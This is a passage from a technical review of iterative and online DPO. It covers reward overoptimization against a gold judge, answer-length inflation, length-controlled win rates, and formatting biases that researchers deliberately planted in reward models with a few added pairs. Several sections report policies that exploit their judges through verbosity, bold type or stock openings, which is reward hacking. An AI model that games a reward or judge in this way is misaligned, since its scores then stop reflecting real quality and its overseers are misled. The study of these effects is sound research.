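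Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with a conventional reward model in place of the prompted judge, PaLM 2-L. The resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the one trained with PaLM 2-L. They attribute the gap to the reward model being frozen, but PaLM 2-L was frozen too, so freezing alone can't explain it. A large general-purpose model may judge unfamiliar answers better than a reward model fitted to one dataset. The comparison covers only the finished policies, so it doesn't show whether quality under the reward model peaked and fell or just rose more slowly.

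### An experiment that tracked both scores

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tracked both the proxy and the gold score during online DPO on short-story writing, using only Qwen3 models. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then froze it, used it to label other pairs of human-written stories, and trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels.

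There were two kinds of smaller judge. An Answer-Only judge outputs just a verdict and was trained to imitate the gold judge's verdicts. A Thinking judge writes out its reasoning first and was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to give correct verdicts. Because the training methods also differ, the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. A frozen judge compared each pair in both orders, and the trainer discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. The policy then learned from the remaining pairs with the DPO loss, a beta of 0.02 and a frozen reference. Most runs lasted about 460 steps, with an evaluation every ten steps.

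Raychev and colleagues turned comparisons between these snapshots into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 about 91%. Each judge's ratings have their own scale, so a gold rating of 800 can't be compared with a proxy rating of 1,800, but changes within each scale are meaningful.

### The fall under a Thinking judge

The run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a trained Thinking judge of the same size shows overoptimization as measured by the gold judge. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the Thinking judge's rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. By the Elo formula, the gold judge would pick the step-320 policy's story over the final policy's about 85% of the time, while the Thinking judge would pick the final policy's about 72% of the time.

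Raychev and colleagues tested eight combinations of policy and judge size with both Thinking and Answer-Only judges. In these runs, the gold rating fell from its peak by an average of 130 points by the end with Thinking judges and 60 with Answer-Only judges. Some of this is noise, since the policy that ended at 501 had been at 577 ten steps earlier. Another policy, trained by a Thinking judge without any specialized training, rose from 414 to 542 over the same ten steps.

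The peak is the highest of about 47 noisy ratings, so a run that had levelled off would still seem to decline from it. Suppose a policy's true rating stayed flat over its last ten snapshots, and each measurement had random error with a standard deviation of 40 points. The best of the ten would then exceed the last by about 62 points on average. The 60-point loss under Answer-Only judges could therefore be noise around a plateau, but the 300-point fall is much too large for that.

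A Thinking judge does not always cause an early fall in quality. The timing of the peak in gold rating depended on the sizes of both the policy and the judge. With a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy near step 130. A larger Thinking judge delayed the 4-billion-parameter policy's peak, to step 460 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and step 440 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

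One possible explanation is that a more capable policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. The result seems to conflict with two earlier ones. Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely affected the KL divergence at which quality peaked, but a larger policy might reach that divergence in fewer steps. The offline DPO experiments found that larger models degraded less, but there the policy supplied its own implicit reward, so the reward model grew with the policy. In the online experiment, the judge stayed the same size as the policy grew.

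### Why the more accurate judge trained worse policies

Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than Answer-Only judges of the same size. But Answer-Only judges produced the higher gold peak in seven of the eight combinations, and their average lead across all eight was 126 points. In five combinations, the 95% interval for the gap was entirely above zero, though these intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

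Higher accuracy didn't guarantee a better policy, even between versions of the same judge. Raychev and colleagues saved versions of the 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge during its training and trained a separate policy with each. The version from step 250 was 79.2% accurate and produced a better policy than the version from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate.

The three-answer example in the previous section gives one reason this can happen: accuracy on the answers available at the start doesn't show how a judge will rank the answers that become common later. Another reason is that the effect of an error depends on which pair it affects. Let $\Delta$ be $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, the margin that DPO tries to increase, for a pair on which the gold judge has picked the winner. If a smaller judge picks the other answer, the gradient of the loss changes by

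$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

This holds whatever the size of the margin, so the policy's confidence in the right answer does not protect it. Errors add up when they all favour the same trick, whereas errors that push the policy in unrelated directions partly cancel. A judge that makes fewer mistakes can therefore do more harm if its mistakes are consistent. Raychev and colleagues offer the formula as a possible explanation, but they did not measure these effects in their runs.

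### Weaker regularization raised quality

Within the range that Raychev and colleagues tested, a smaller beta raised the gold score, although it might be expected to bring on the fall sooner. With an Answer-Only judge, the highest gold rating among snapshots with a recorded KL divergence was 357 at a beta of 0.1 and 1,122 at a beta of 0.002. The last snapshot of each run has no such record, and at a beta of 0.1 it rated slightly higher, at about 378. The betas in between mostly followed the same trend, except that 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The judge's own ratings also rose, so the extra optimization improved both scores.

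This is consistent with the hump, because the runs with a large beta had hardly moved. The run with a beta of 0.1 had a gold rating of 357 at a recorded KL divergence of 0.061, while the run with the smallest beta had a rating of 1,122 at a divergence of 0.887. These figures are rough because the analysis smoothed them before saving, but their ordering suggests that every run was still on the rising side of the curve.

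The test also stopped at step 260, while the fall under the Thinking judge began only after step 320. It used an Answer-Only judge, and late losses with that kind of judge were small. The experiment shows that a beta of 0.1 was too cautious for training this short. It doesn't show that 0.002 is safe, because quality might have peaked and declined in a longer run, or in one of the same length with a less reliable judge.

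### How far to trust the gold judge

The gold judge was trained on votes on human-written stories. Nobody has established that its judgments remain reliable on stories written by a heavily trained policy, so a drop in its rating may not mean that readers would like the stories less, and a rise may be just as misleading. When the gold rating peaked in the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and an Answer-Only judge of the same size, 94% of the stories began with the same line. The gold judge compares stories in pairs, so it has no direct way to penalize repetition across prompts.

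The gold judge may also have the same blind spots as the smaller Answer-Only judges it trained, because it is Answer-Only itself and comes from the same model family. If so, policies that exploited those blind spots would keep a high gold rating, and part of the apparent advantage of Answer-Only judges would be an artefact.

Raychev and colleagues had a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare 80 pairs of stories from policies at their gold peaks. It preferred the story from the policy trained by an Answer-Only judge in 42 cases, or 52.5% (95% interval 42% to 63%). This result is inconclusive and weaker than the gold ratings suggest. With 4-billion-parameter training judges, the gold gap of 135 points implies a win rate of about 69%, but the Answer-Only policy won 17 of 40 comparisons under the Qwen3 judge. With 14-billion-parameter training judges, the gap of 269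 points implies about 82%, but it won 25 of 40. The gold gaps are uncertain enough that the gold judge and the Qwen3 judge might still agree.

This check compared one peak with another. No independent judge compared a peak with the end of the same run, so the gold judge is the only evidence for the fall from 803 to 501.

### Three rounds of iterative DPO

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) measured quality after each of three large rounds. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, and split their prompts between the rounds. They compared iterative DPO with three other methods. XPO adds a term to the DPO loss that encourages the policy to explore. SimPO drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over the length of the answer. POWER-DL, their own method, favours answers that the data cover well and reduces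 the influence of labels that look untrustworthy.

The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a strong language model compares the policy's answers with a baseline model's. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Method | AlpacaEval, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Arena-Hard, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 37.8 | 38.8 |
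| XPO | 41.0 | 41.3 | 42.4 | 32.6 | 36.3 | 35.7 |
| SimPO | 38.9 | 41.2 | 42.0 | 28.7 | 28.9 | 32.6 |
| POWER-DL | 41.4 | 43.5 | 46.6 | 34.4 | 39.8 | 42.1 |

The original model scored 33.4 on AlpacaEval and 23.0 on Arena-Hard. Iterative DPO gained 6.6 points on AlpacaEval in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 0.2 in the third. It gained 8.6, 6.2 and 1.0 points on Arena-Hard. The only decline in the table is XPO's 0.6-point drop on Arena-Hard, which is well within the sampling error of a benchmark with a few hundred prompts.

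POWER-DL gained another 3.1 points on AlpacaEval in the third round, so the benchmarks had not reached a ceiling. DPO or its training data must have limited DPO's results. Rashidinejad and Tian blame chance errors in preference labels. If a poor answer appears in only one comparison and wins it by chance, DPO raises that answer's probability. They prove that in some problems with three possible answers, this gives DPO about a one-in-ten chance of learning a clearly inferior policy, even if good answers are well represented. DPO can also lower the probability of a good answer that loses its only comparison. Labels from a reward model are less random, but the reward model may have learned the same kind of error from too little data.

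Three rounds may also have achieved no more than one. When DPO trained on all the prompts in a single round, the policy scored 44.2 on AlpacaEval and 38.4 on Arena-Hard. Three rounds on portions of the same prompts reached 42.4 and 38.8. Rashidinejad and Tian didn't design the two experiments to test this, so differences in training settings could explain the difference in scores. Still, the rise from round one to round three may largely come from training on more prompts.

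Chat benchmarks can also miss losses in other abilities. In a separate single-round experiment that started from a model without preference training, SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 8.0 to 25.4, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 37.1% to 23.4%. DPO raised the win rate to 18.5, while GSM8K accuracy fell to 32.5%. The three-round results include only the chat benchmarks, so they would not show a similar loss in math accuracy.

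### When to expect a fall, a plateau or further gains

Continued gains appear when the policy has not moved far, as in the test of small betas, or when the judge is much stronger than the policy. Guo and colleagues' online run used 128 pairs per step for more than 4,000 steps, a total of over 500,000 pairs. Raychev and colleagues' main runs generated about 88,000 pairs, and one of them still ended in a steep fall. The tasks and betas differ, but the PaLM 2-L judge was far larger than the policy it trained, whereas the Thinking judge in the steepest documented fall was the same size as its policy. Judges clearly differ in how much training they can support, and stronger judges seem to support more.

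A plateau is harder to interpret because it can have two causes. The policy may have stopped changing, perhaps because it already separates most pairs by a wide margin. Or it may still be changing, with real improvements and new exploits cancelling each other out. The proxy reward should level off in the first case and keep rising in the second. Rashidinejad and Tian report only the benchmark results, so their plateau could be either. If it is the second, quality might well fall in a fourth round.

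The fall under the Thinking judge can't have come from the compounding that Fu and Xue describe, in which a flawed policy becomes the next reference, because the reference policy stayed frozen throughout that run. Errors could still have compounded through the samples, since the policy carried over from each step to the next and shaped the stories the judge received. But offline DPO also declined within a single pass over fixed answers, where neither kind of compounding could occur.

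## How much longer do answers become from round to round?

Without length control, answers can more than double in length between the first and third rounds. In one experiment with a frozen reward model, a 7-billion-parameter policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters after one round of DPO to about 5,600 after three. Some newer recipes lengthen answers by only about 15% over the same number of rounds. A length penalty can stop the growth without lowering quality on most measures, but other abilities can still decline while length stays constant.

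### Why length is so easy to exploit

A policy can write longer answers without any new knowledge, by adding an example or restating a point. If the judge even slightly favors long answers, this raises the policy's score.

In the human preference data behind many reward models, preferred answers tend to be longer than rejected ones. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the difference in two public datasets. In Anthropic's dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rejected ones 75.7. For summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

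These gaps are small, but offline DPO made them large. Park and colleagues trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on each dataset, and the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller betas gave longer answers. Length explained little or none of the variation in the policy's implicit reward on the dataset's answers, but it explained 30–46% on answers the trained policy wrote, because the policy had extended a weak tendency to lengths beyond those in the training data.

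The DPO formula suggests one reason. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too. When the policy writes the answer, each token's expected contribution is a KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's predictions, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to get more implicit reward, whether or not they are better. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, $h$ would be 2 for a 100-token answer and 10 for a 500-token one. If the answer comes from another source, a token's expected contribution can be negative.

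If a separate judge picks the winners, its bias can also affect answer length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares asking GPT-4o to label pairs of answers with always choosing the larger model's answer from the same pairs. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval than the other policy.

Repeated preference training makes answers shorter, not longer, when the judge favors shorter ones. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the judge chose the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs on which its verdicts agreed. Average length fell from 237 characters to 151 after the first iteration of DPO and to 75 after the second.

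### How a length-controlled win rate works

AlpacaEval's raw win rate, based on a GPT-4 judge's preferences over 805 prompts, is easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model, GPT-4 Preview, to answer in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own normal answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise instead, the rate fell to 22.9%.

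Their correction estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if both answers had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the model and $b$ the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference across prompts. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for prompts on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the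 length term set to zero.

For example, suppose the model term is −0.2, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the prompt term is zero. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the model wins about 60% of raw comparisons, but it would win 45% at equal length.

With the correction, GPT-4 Preview's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when it was told to be concise to 51.6% when it was told to be detailed. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models this improvement falls just short of conventional statistical significance ($p = 0.07$).

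The correction is imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that one model's length-controlled rate still ranged from 23% to 29% when the requested length changed. Judging from the formula, the correction may also work poorly when nearly every answer is far longer than the baseline's, because the length term then barely varies between prompts and the regression can't easily separate it from the model term. Dubois and colleagues also shrink $\phi$ a little towards zero, to stop developers from gaming the score by cutting bad answers short. In doubtful cases the regression therefore attributes the preference to the model rather than to length, so the corrected rate may be too high for the most verbose policies.

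### Three rounds with a frozen reward model

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares iterative DPO with and without a length penalty. Training started from openchat-3.5-0106, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and used Starling-RM-34B as a frozen reward model. The first round used the top two answers to each prompt in Nectar, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. The reward model had also been trained on Nectar. In rounds two and three, the latest policy wrote two answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the winner. Each round started from the latest policy and used it as the reference.

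| Policy | Average length | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,376 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | about 2,060 | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | about 5,600 | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with penalty | 2,045 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

The lengths, in characters, and the first two win rates come from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Preview's answers average 2,049 characters. The one-round length comes from the penalized run, which had no penalty in its first round. On MT-Bench, a GPT-4 judge scores answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale.

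Answer length grew by about half in the first round and then by a factor of 2.7 over the next two. Liu and colleagues describe the final answers as full of meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. They report this policy's length-controlled win rate as 12% in the text but 45.5% in the table. The raw win rate is 57.6%, about 12 points above the table's figure, so they appear to have confused the gap between the two rates with the length-controlled rate itself.

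The benchmarks give conflicting evidence on whether the extra rounds helped. Between one round and three, the length-controlled rate rose by 15.9 points, while Arena-Hard fell by 4 points and MT-Bench by 0.09. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so its change is too small to mean much. Arena-Hard has 500, which makes its fall suggestive but still uncertain. The fall is more striking if the Arena-Hard judge also favours long answers, because the policy was writing almost three times as much. The length correction may work less well on very long answers, which could explain part of the conflict.

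Liu and colleagues did not publish the reward model's scores for the unpenalized run, so its proxy reward can't be compared with these results. Extra passes over the first round's data brought no significant gains, so the growth came with new answers.

### What a length penalty fixes

Park and colleagues derived the penalty by replacing the reward $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. If we solve for the best policy and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry formula, as in ordinary DPO, the loss for each pair becomes

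$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,] + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

Liu and colleagues used this loss with $\alpha = 0.02$ from the second round on. At the start of a round, ordinary DPO gives each pair a weight of one half. With the penalty, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser gets a weight of 0.12, and a pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.88. The policy still learns from longer winners, but much less than from shorter ones.

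The penalty also accumulates across rounds at the same rate as the reward model's bias towards length, because it is part of the reward. This assumes that the reference model is updated each round and that training is exact.

| Penalized run | Average length | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (no penalty yet) | 2,058 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 73.7 |
| Round 2 | 1,938 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 66.4 |
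| Round 3 | 2,045 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 65.8 |

Answers stayed near 2,000 characters while both win rates rose by about 20 points. The reward model's average score for the policy's answers also rose, from −5.28 for round two's training answers to −4.31 for round three's.

Accuracy on the GSM8K math problems nevertheless fell by almost 8 points, mostly in round two. Longer answers can't be the cause, since length barely changed. The penalty might have contributed by discouraging the policy from writing out its working. GSM8K results for the unpenalized run would have tested this, but Liu and colleagues did not publish them. Training on chat prompts with a chat reward model could also have reduced math ability, with or without a penalty.

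### When the policy judges its own answers

Answers also grow when the policy serves as its own judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human-written conversations and examples of grading. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and gave each one three scores out of 5. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answer with the highest average score over the one with the lowest. The judge therefore improves or deteriorates with the policy instead of staying fixed.

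Average length on AlpacaEval rose 42% in the first round of DPO, from 1,092 to 1,552, and 64% in the second, to 2,552. The second round used 6,942 pairs, compared with 3,964 in the first, so the larger increase may reflect more training data rather than acceleration from feedback. Yuan and colleagues also used another language model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each round, and any bias toward length in that model would have favoured checkpoints that gave longer answers.

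The raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Yuan and colleagues did not publish length-controlled rates, and they acknowledge that length may have contributed to the gains. MT-Bench scores also rose, from 6.78 to 7.25, but accuracy fell on several tests with definite answers, including GSM8K, where it fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

Three of the authors also compared each version with the SFT baseline on 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer, and the majority decided. Later versions won by larger margins. This agrees with GPT-4's verdicts, but with only 50 prompts, each win rate is uncertain by up to about 14 points either way. The raters made no adjustment for length, so we can't tell whether they preferred better content or longer answers.

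Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, introduced DICE, a method that doesn't use even a grading prompt. It starts from a model already trained with DPO, samples 16 new answers per prompt, ranks them by the model's own implicit reward, and trains on the best and worst. In the first round, the best answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the worst. The sum over tokens described above would produce this kind of length bias.

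DICE counters it when choosing the pairs. It subtracts $\alpha$ times the answer's length from the reward and searches for the $\alpha$ that brings the average length difference closest to zero. With the value it found, the winners were on average 21 characters shorter than the losers. DICE also replays old data by mixing some of the original preference pairs into each round. The results below are for a policy based on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, after one round. Its length-controlled win rate before that round was 12.7%.

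| Training pairs | Average length | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs, no length adjustment | 2,570 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| New pairs, balanced for length | 2,109 | 18.9 | 19.3 |
| New pairs, twice that adjustment | 876 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Half old pairs, no length adjustment | 2,600 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Half old pairs, balanced for length | 1,848 | 19.0 | 17.7 |
| Half old pairs, twice that adjustment | 1,185 | 14.9 | 10.8 |

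Balancing the pairs shortened the answers and, when all the pairs were new, raised the length-controlled rate by 5.6 points. Replay alone did not shorten them. Chen and colleagues also tried the penalty in the DPO loss. With the stronger of two settings, answers averaged 2,030 characters and the length-controlled rate was 16.0%, below the 18.9% from balanced pairs of similar length. A finer search over settings might have narrowed that gap.

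The adjustment did not prevent a later decline. With both replay and balanced pairs, the Zephyr policy's length-controlled rate rose from 19.0% to 20.7% and then fell to 14.0% over three rounds. The rate for a policy based on Llama 3 rose from 25.1% to 27.6% and then fell to 20.6%. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the decline.

Lengths for the later rounds are not reported, but answers probably kept getting longer despite the balanced pairs, judging by the gap between raw and length-controlled win rates. The Llama 3 policy's raw rate exceeded its length-controlled rate by 0.7 points after one round, 3.4 after two and 5.6 after three. For Zephyr, the gap rose from −1.4 to 1.3 points. Raw win rates also fell in round three, so the length correction did not cause the decline.

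### Do newer recipes still lengthen answers?

Answers grow longer in many experiments, but the amount varies widely. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) follows three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative method that trains on pairwise judgments with a contrastive loss similar to DPO's. Answers grew in every round, from an average of 3,281 characters after the first to 3,786 after the third. This 15% increase over two rounds is much smaller than the 134% in Yuan and colleagues' experiment and the roughly 170% in Liu and colleagues' unpenalized run. The answers were already long after round one, which may have left less to gain from further growth.

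Quality appeared to rise along with length. Direct Nash Optimization's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 39.0% to 41.6% and then 45.3%, while three passes of offline DPO reached 37.0%. But the comparison with offline DPO depends on the opponent. Against an older version of GPT-4, the offline model's length-controlled win rate was 66.4%, higher than that of the first two rounds of Direct Nash Optimization.

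Other 2026 results look worse. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several iterative methods that rely on a preference model with multiple dimensions of quality. By the third round, their answers averaged 2,400 to 3,300 in length, while their length-controlled win rates stalled. The paper labels these lengths as tokens, but they resemble AlpacaEval's usual character counts. The paper's own reinforcement-learning method rescales each dimension so that none can dominate the total, and reduces the weight of any dimension whose influence starts to grow. Its answers stayed near 1,600, and its length-controlled win rate was the highest in the comparison.

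Fu and Xue found that the length-controlled win rate of ordinary iterative DPO fell from 28.7% in round two to 23.4% in round three. When they used a weighted blend of earlier policies as the reference, the rate kept improving and reached 38.8%. Length control is supposed to remove the effect of answer length, so verbosity alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

### Are longer answers simply better?

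Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more of what the user needs. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide a judge's preference into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. They find that length influences judges through information mass. If the extra information is useful, a length-controlled win rate underrates the model.

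Several results above support this view. Liu and colleagues' first round made answers about 50% longer and raised the length-controlled win rate by 12 points. In DICE, forcing answers down to 876 characters lowered even the length-controlled rate, so shorter answers aren't always better. Between one and three rounds of DPO without a length penalty, Liu and colleagues' raw win rate rose by 27 points and the length-controlled rate by 16. If these figures are taken at face value, more than half of the improvement was unrelated to length.

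But the objection fails for the later growth, because policies did better when their answers stayed shorter. Liu and colleagues' two three-round runs used the same starting model, prompts and reward model. The penalized policy wrote answers about a third as long and scored higher on the length-controlled rate, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Only the raw AlpacaEval rate favoured the longer answers, by 7 points, and it is the measure that length can most easily inflate. If the extra 3,500 characters had been worth much, removing them should have lowered the policy's scores on the other three measures.

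Park and colleagues saw a similar pattern within offline training on Anthropic's dialogues. Within the first tenth of a pass through the data, the ordinary policy's answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Its win rate peaked at that point, and afterwards only length and KL divergence increased. The penalized policy kept improving for two passes and ended with a higher win rate, answers slightly more than half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that the ordinary policy quickly learned to exploit length and never learned subtler features of good answers.

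*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) also reports a reinforcement-learning experiment in which longer answers weren't better. With a frozen reward, average answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training. With a reward that the developers kept refitting, it rose only from 553 to 648, and the resulting policy won 84% of direct comparisons with the policy trained on the frozen reward. Refitting changes more than length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of verbosity.

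## What else about the style changes, and does correcting one bias feed another?

Lists and bold type become more common during repeated preference training, and correcting one bias can make another problem worse. In one experiment, researchers planted a bias towards formatting in a reward model, and three rounds of iterative DPO raised the share of answers containing bold type from 0.4% to 27%. Math and coding scores improved or barely changed, so the change in style may have been harmless. In another experiment, a length penalty made answers shorter, but the model also became more confident and less accurate.

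### Which features judges favour

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list formatting and an authoritative tone among the features that policies exploit, because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how strongly judges favour six such features. They took answers containing a feature, removed only that feature, and asked each judge to choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would choose the version with the feature about half the time. The table gives the measured percentages, each from 200 pairs.

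| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 89.5 | 95.5 | 77.5 |
| Lists | 75.8 | 68.5 | 84.0 |
| Emojis | 86.8 | 15.0 | 28.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5 | 28.5 | 38.0 |
| Links | 87.3 | 64.5 | 62.0 |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8 | 59.5 | 30.5 |

FsfairX is a reward model with 8 billion parameters. OffsetBias is the same model after other researchers retrained it to remove several biases, though not those towards formatting. The retraining weakened the preference for bold type but strengthened the one for lists. It also turned a mild preference for an affirmative tone, such as opening with "Sure, here are five countries", into a clear preference against it.

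Judges can disagree completely about a feature. Training on GPT-4's verdicts rewards a policy for adding emojis, while training on FsfairX penalizes it. Like GPT-4, human voters tended to choose answers with bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, but less strongly, and they showed no preference for emojis or links. The human evidence is weaker because it comes from ordinary pairs of answers that also differed in content.

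Formatting can outweigh content. Two models gave the same correct length for a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the response with more rigorous notation. When Zhang and colleagues added bold type to the other response, GPT-4 preferred that one.

### How few examples tilt a reward model

Zhang and colleagues also introduced biases deliberately. They started with a dataset of 71,600 comparisons and removed those containing the format they wanted to study. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

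| Share of added pairs | Preference for bold type | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the full dataset, about 100 pairs were enough to create a strong preference for lists, and about 500 for bold type. This is probably because the two answers in each added pair differed only in that formatting, and the rest of the data contained no counterexamples.

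These proportions show that a format can be rare in the training data and still have a large effect on the reward. The amount of bias might be different with ordinary data, because ordinary pairs also differ in content.

### What training does with the tilt

Best-of-$n$ sampling amplified the biases only moderately. Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reward model with both planted biases, Zhang and colleagues found that as $n$ increased, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Offline DPO from the same starting model also made both formats more common, even with the reward model that had no added pairs.

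The comparison with iterative DPO used a different SFT model, which used less formatting. Offline DPO trained on about 60,000 prompts at once, while iterative DPO used 20,000 in each of three rounds, sampling new answers and updating the reference policy each round. PPO used the same kind of reward model.

| Policy | Bold type | Lists | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
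| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4 | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1 | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8 | 73.6 | 64.0 |

Zhang and colleagues tracked lists and bold type after every round. The first round of iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with three times as many prompts, and later rounds added more. They conclude that sampling new answers lets a policy exploit the reward model's biases more efficiently.

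However, the compared runs also differ in training strength. Because the reference model changed each round, three rounds at the reported beta of 0.1 would equal one round at 0.033 if each were optimized exactly. Offline DPO had only one round at 0.1. A single run with the smaller beta might therefore have produced just as much bold type.

The figures also don't require errors to compound. If bold type always earned the same extra reward, each round of exact optimization would multiply the odds of seeing it by the same factor. Offline DPO multiplied them by about 12. If the first iterative round did the same, two more rounds at that rate would have put bold type in about 86% of answers, far above the observed 27%. This calculation is rough because bold type suits some prompts better than others, but it shows that a large jump in percentage points doesn't necessarily mean a bias is accelerating.

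### Harmless convention or exploitation?

No independent score fell appreciably under iterative DPO. GSM8K accuracy rose by 3.6 points, and the HumanEval difference was one problem. PPO lost 3.3 points on GSM8K, but it produced less formatting than iterative DPO, so formatting is an unlikely cause. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested Dong and colleagues' iterative DPO model, whose reward model had no planted bias. It used bold type in 41.5% of answers and scored 82.1 on GSM8K, higher than any model in the table.

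The length-controlled win rate rose in every round, from 10.2 to 20.7, 28.3 and 33.1. But the judge was a version of GPT-4, which favours the same formats, and AlpacaEval's correction removes only the effect of length, so some of the increase may come from formatting. The math and coding tests avoid this problem, but they don't measure whether readers find answers with more bold type easier to use.

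The researchers designed the planted bias to be unrelated to quality, so the policy exploited the reward model, though there is no evidence that this harmed its answers. Emojis and links would be a better test because GPT-4 favours them and human voters apparently don't, but Zhang and colleagues did not track them during training.

A stock opening may be fine in a single answer but tiresome in hundreds. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the policy was at its peak gold rating when it began 94% of its stories with the same line, but that rating can't directly measure repetition across prompts.

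Variety can also rise and then fall during training. In the earlier example with three possible answers, two answers drawn from the starting policy are identical 66% of the time. This drops to 39% after two exact rounds, because probability has spread from the common answer to the others. It then rises to 59% after four rounds and 91% after six, as the exploit takes over. Someone who compares only the first and last policies can miss the early gain in variety, or mistake a policy that is already losing variety for one that has hardly changed.

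### How a correction can move the problem

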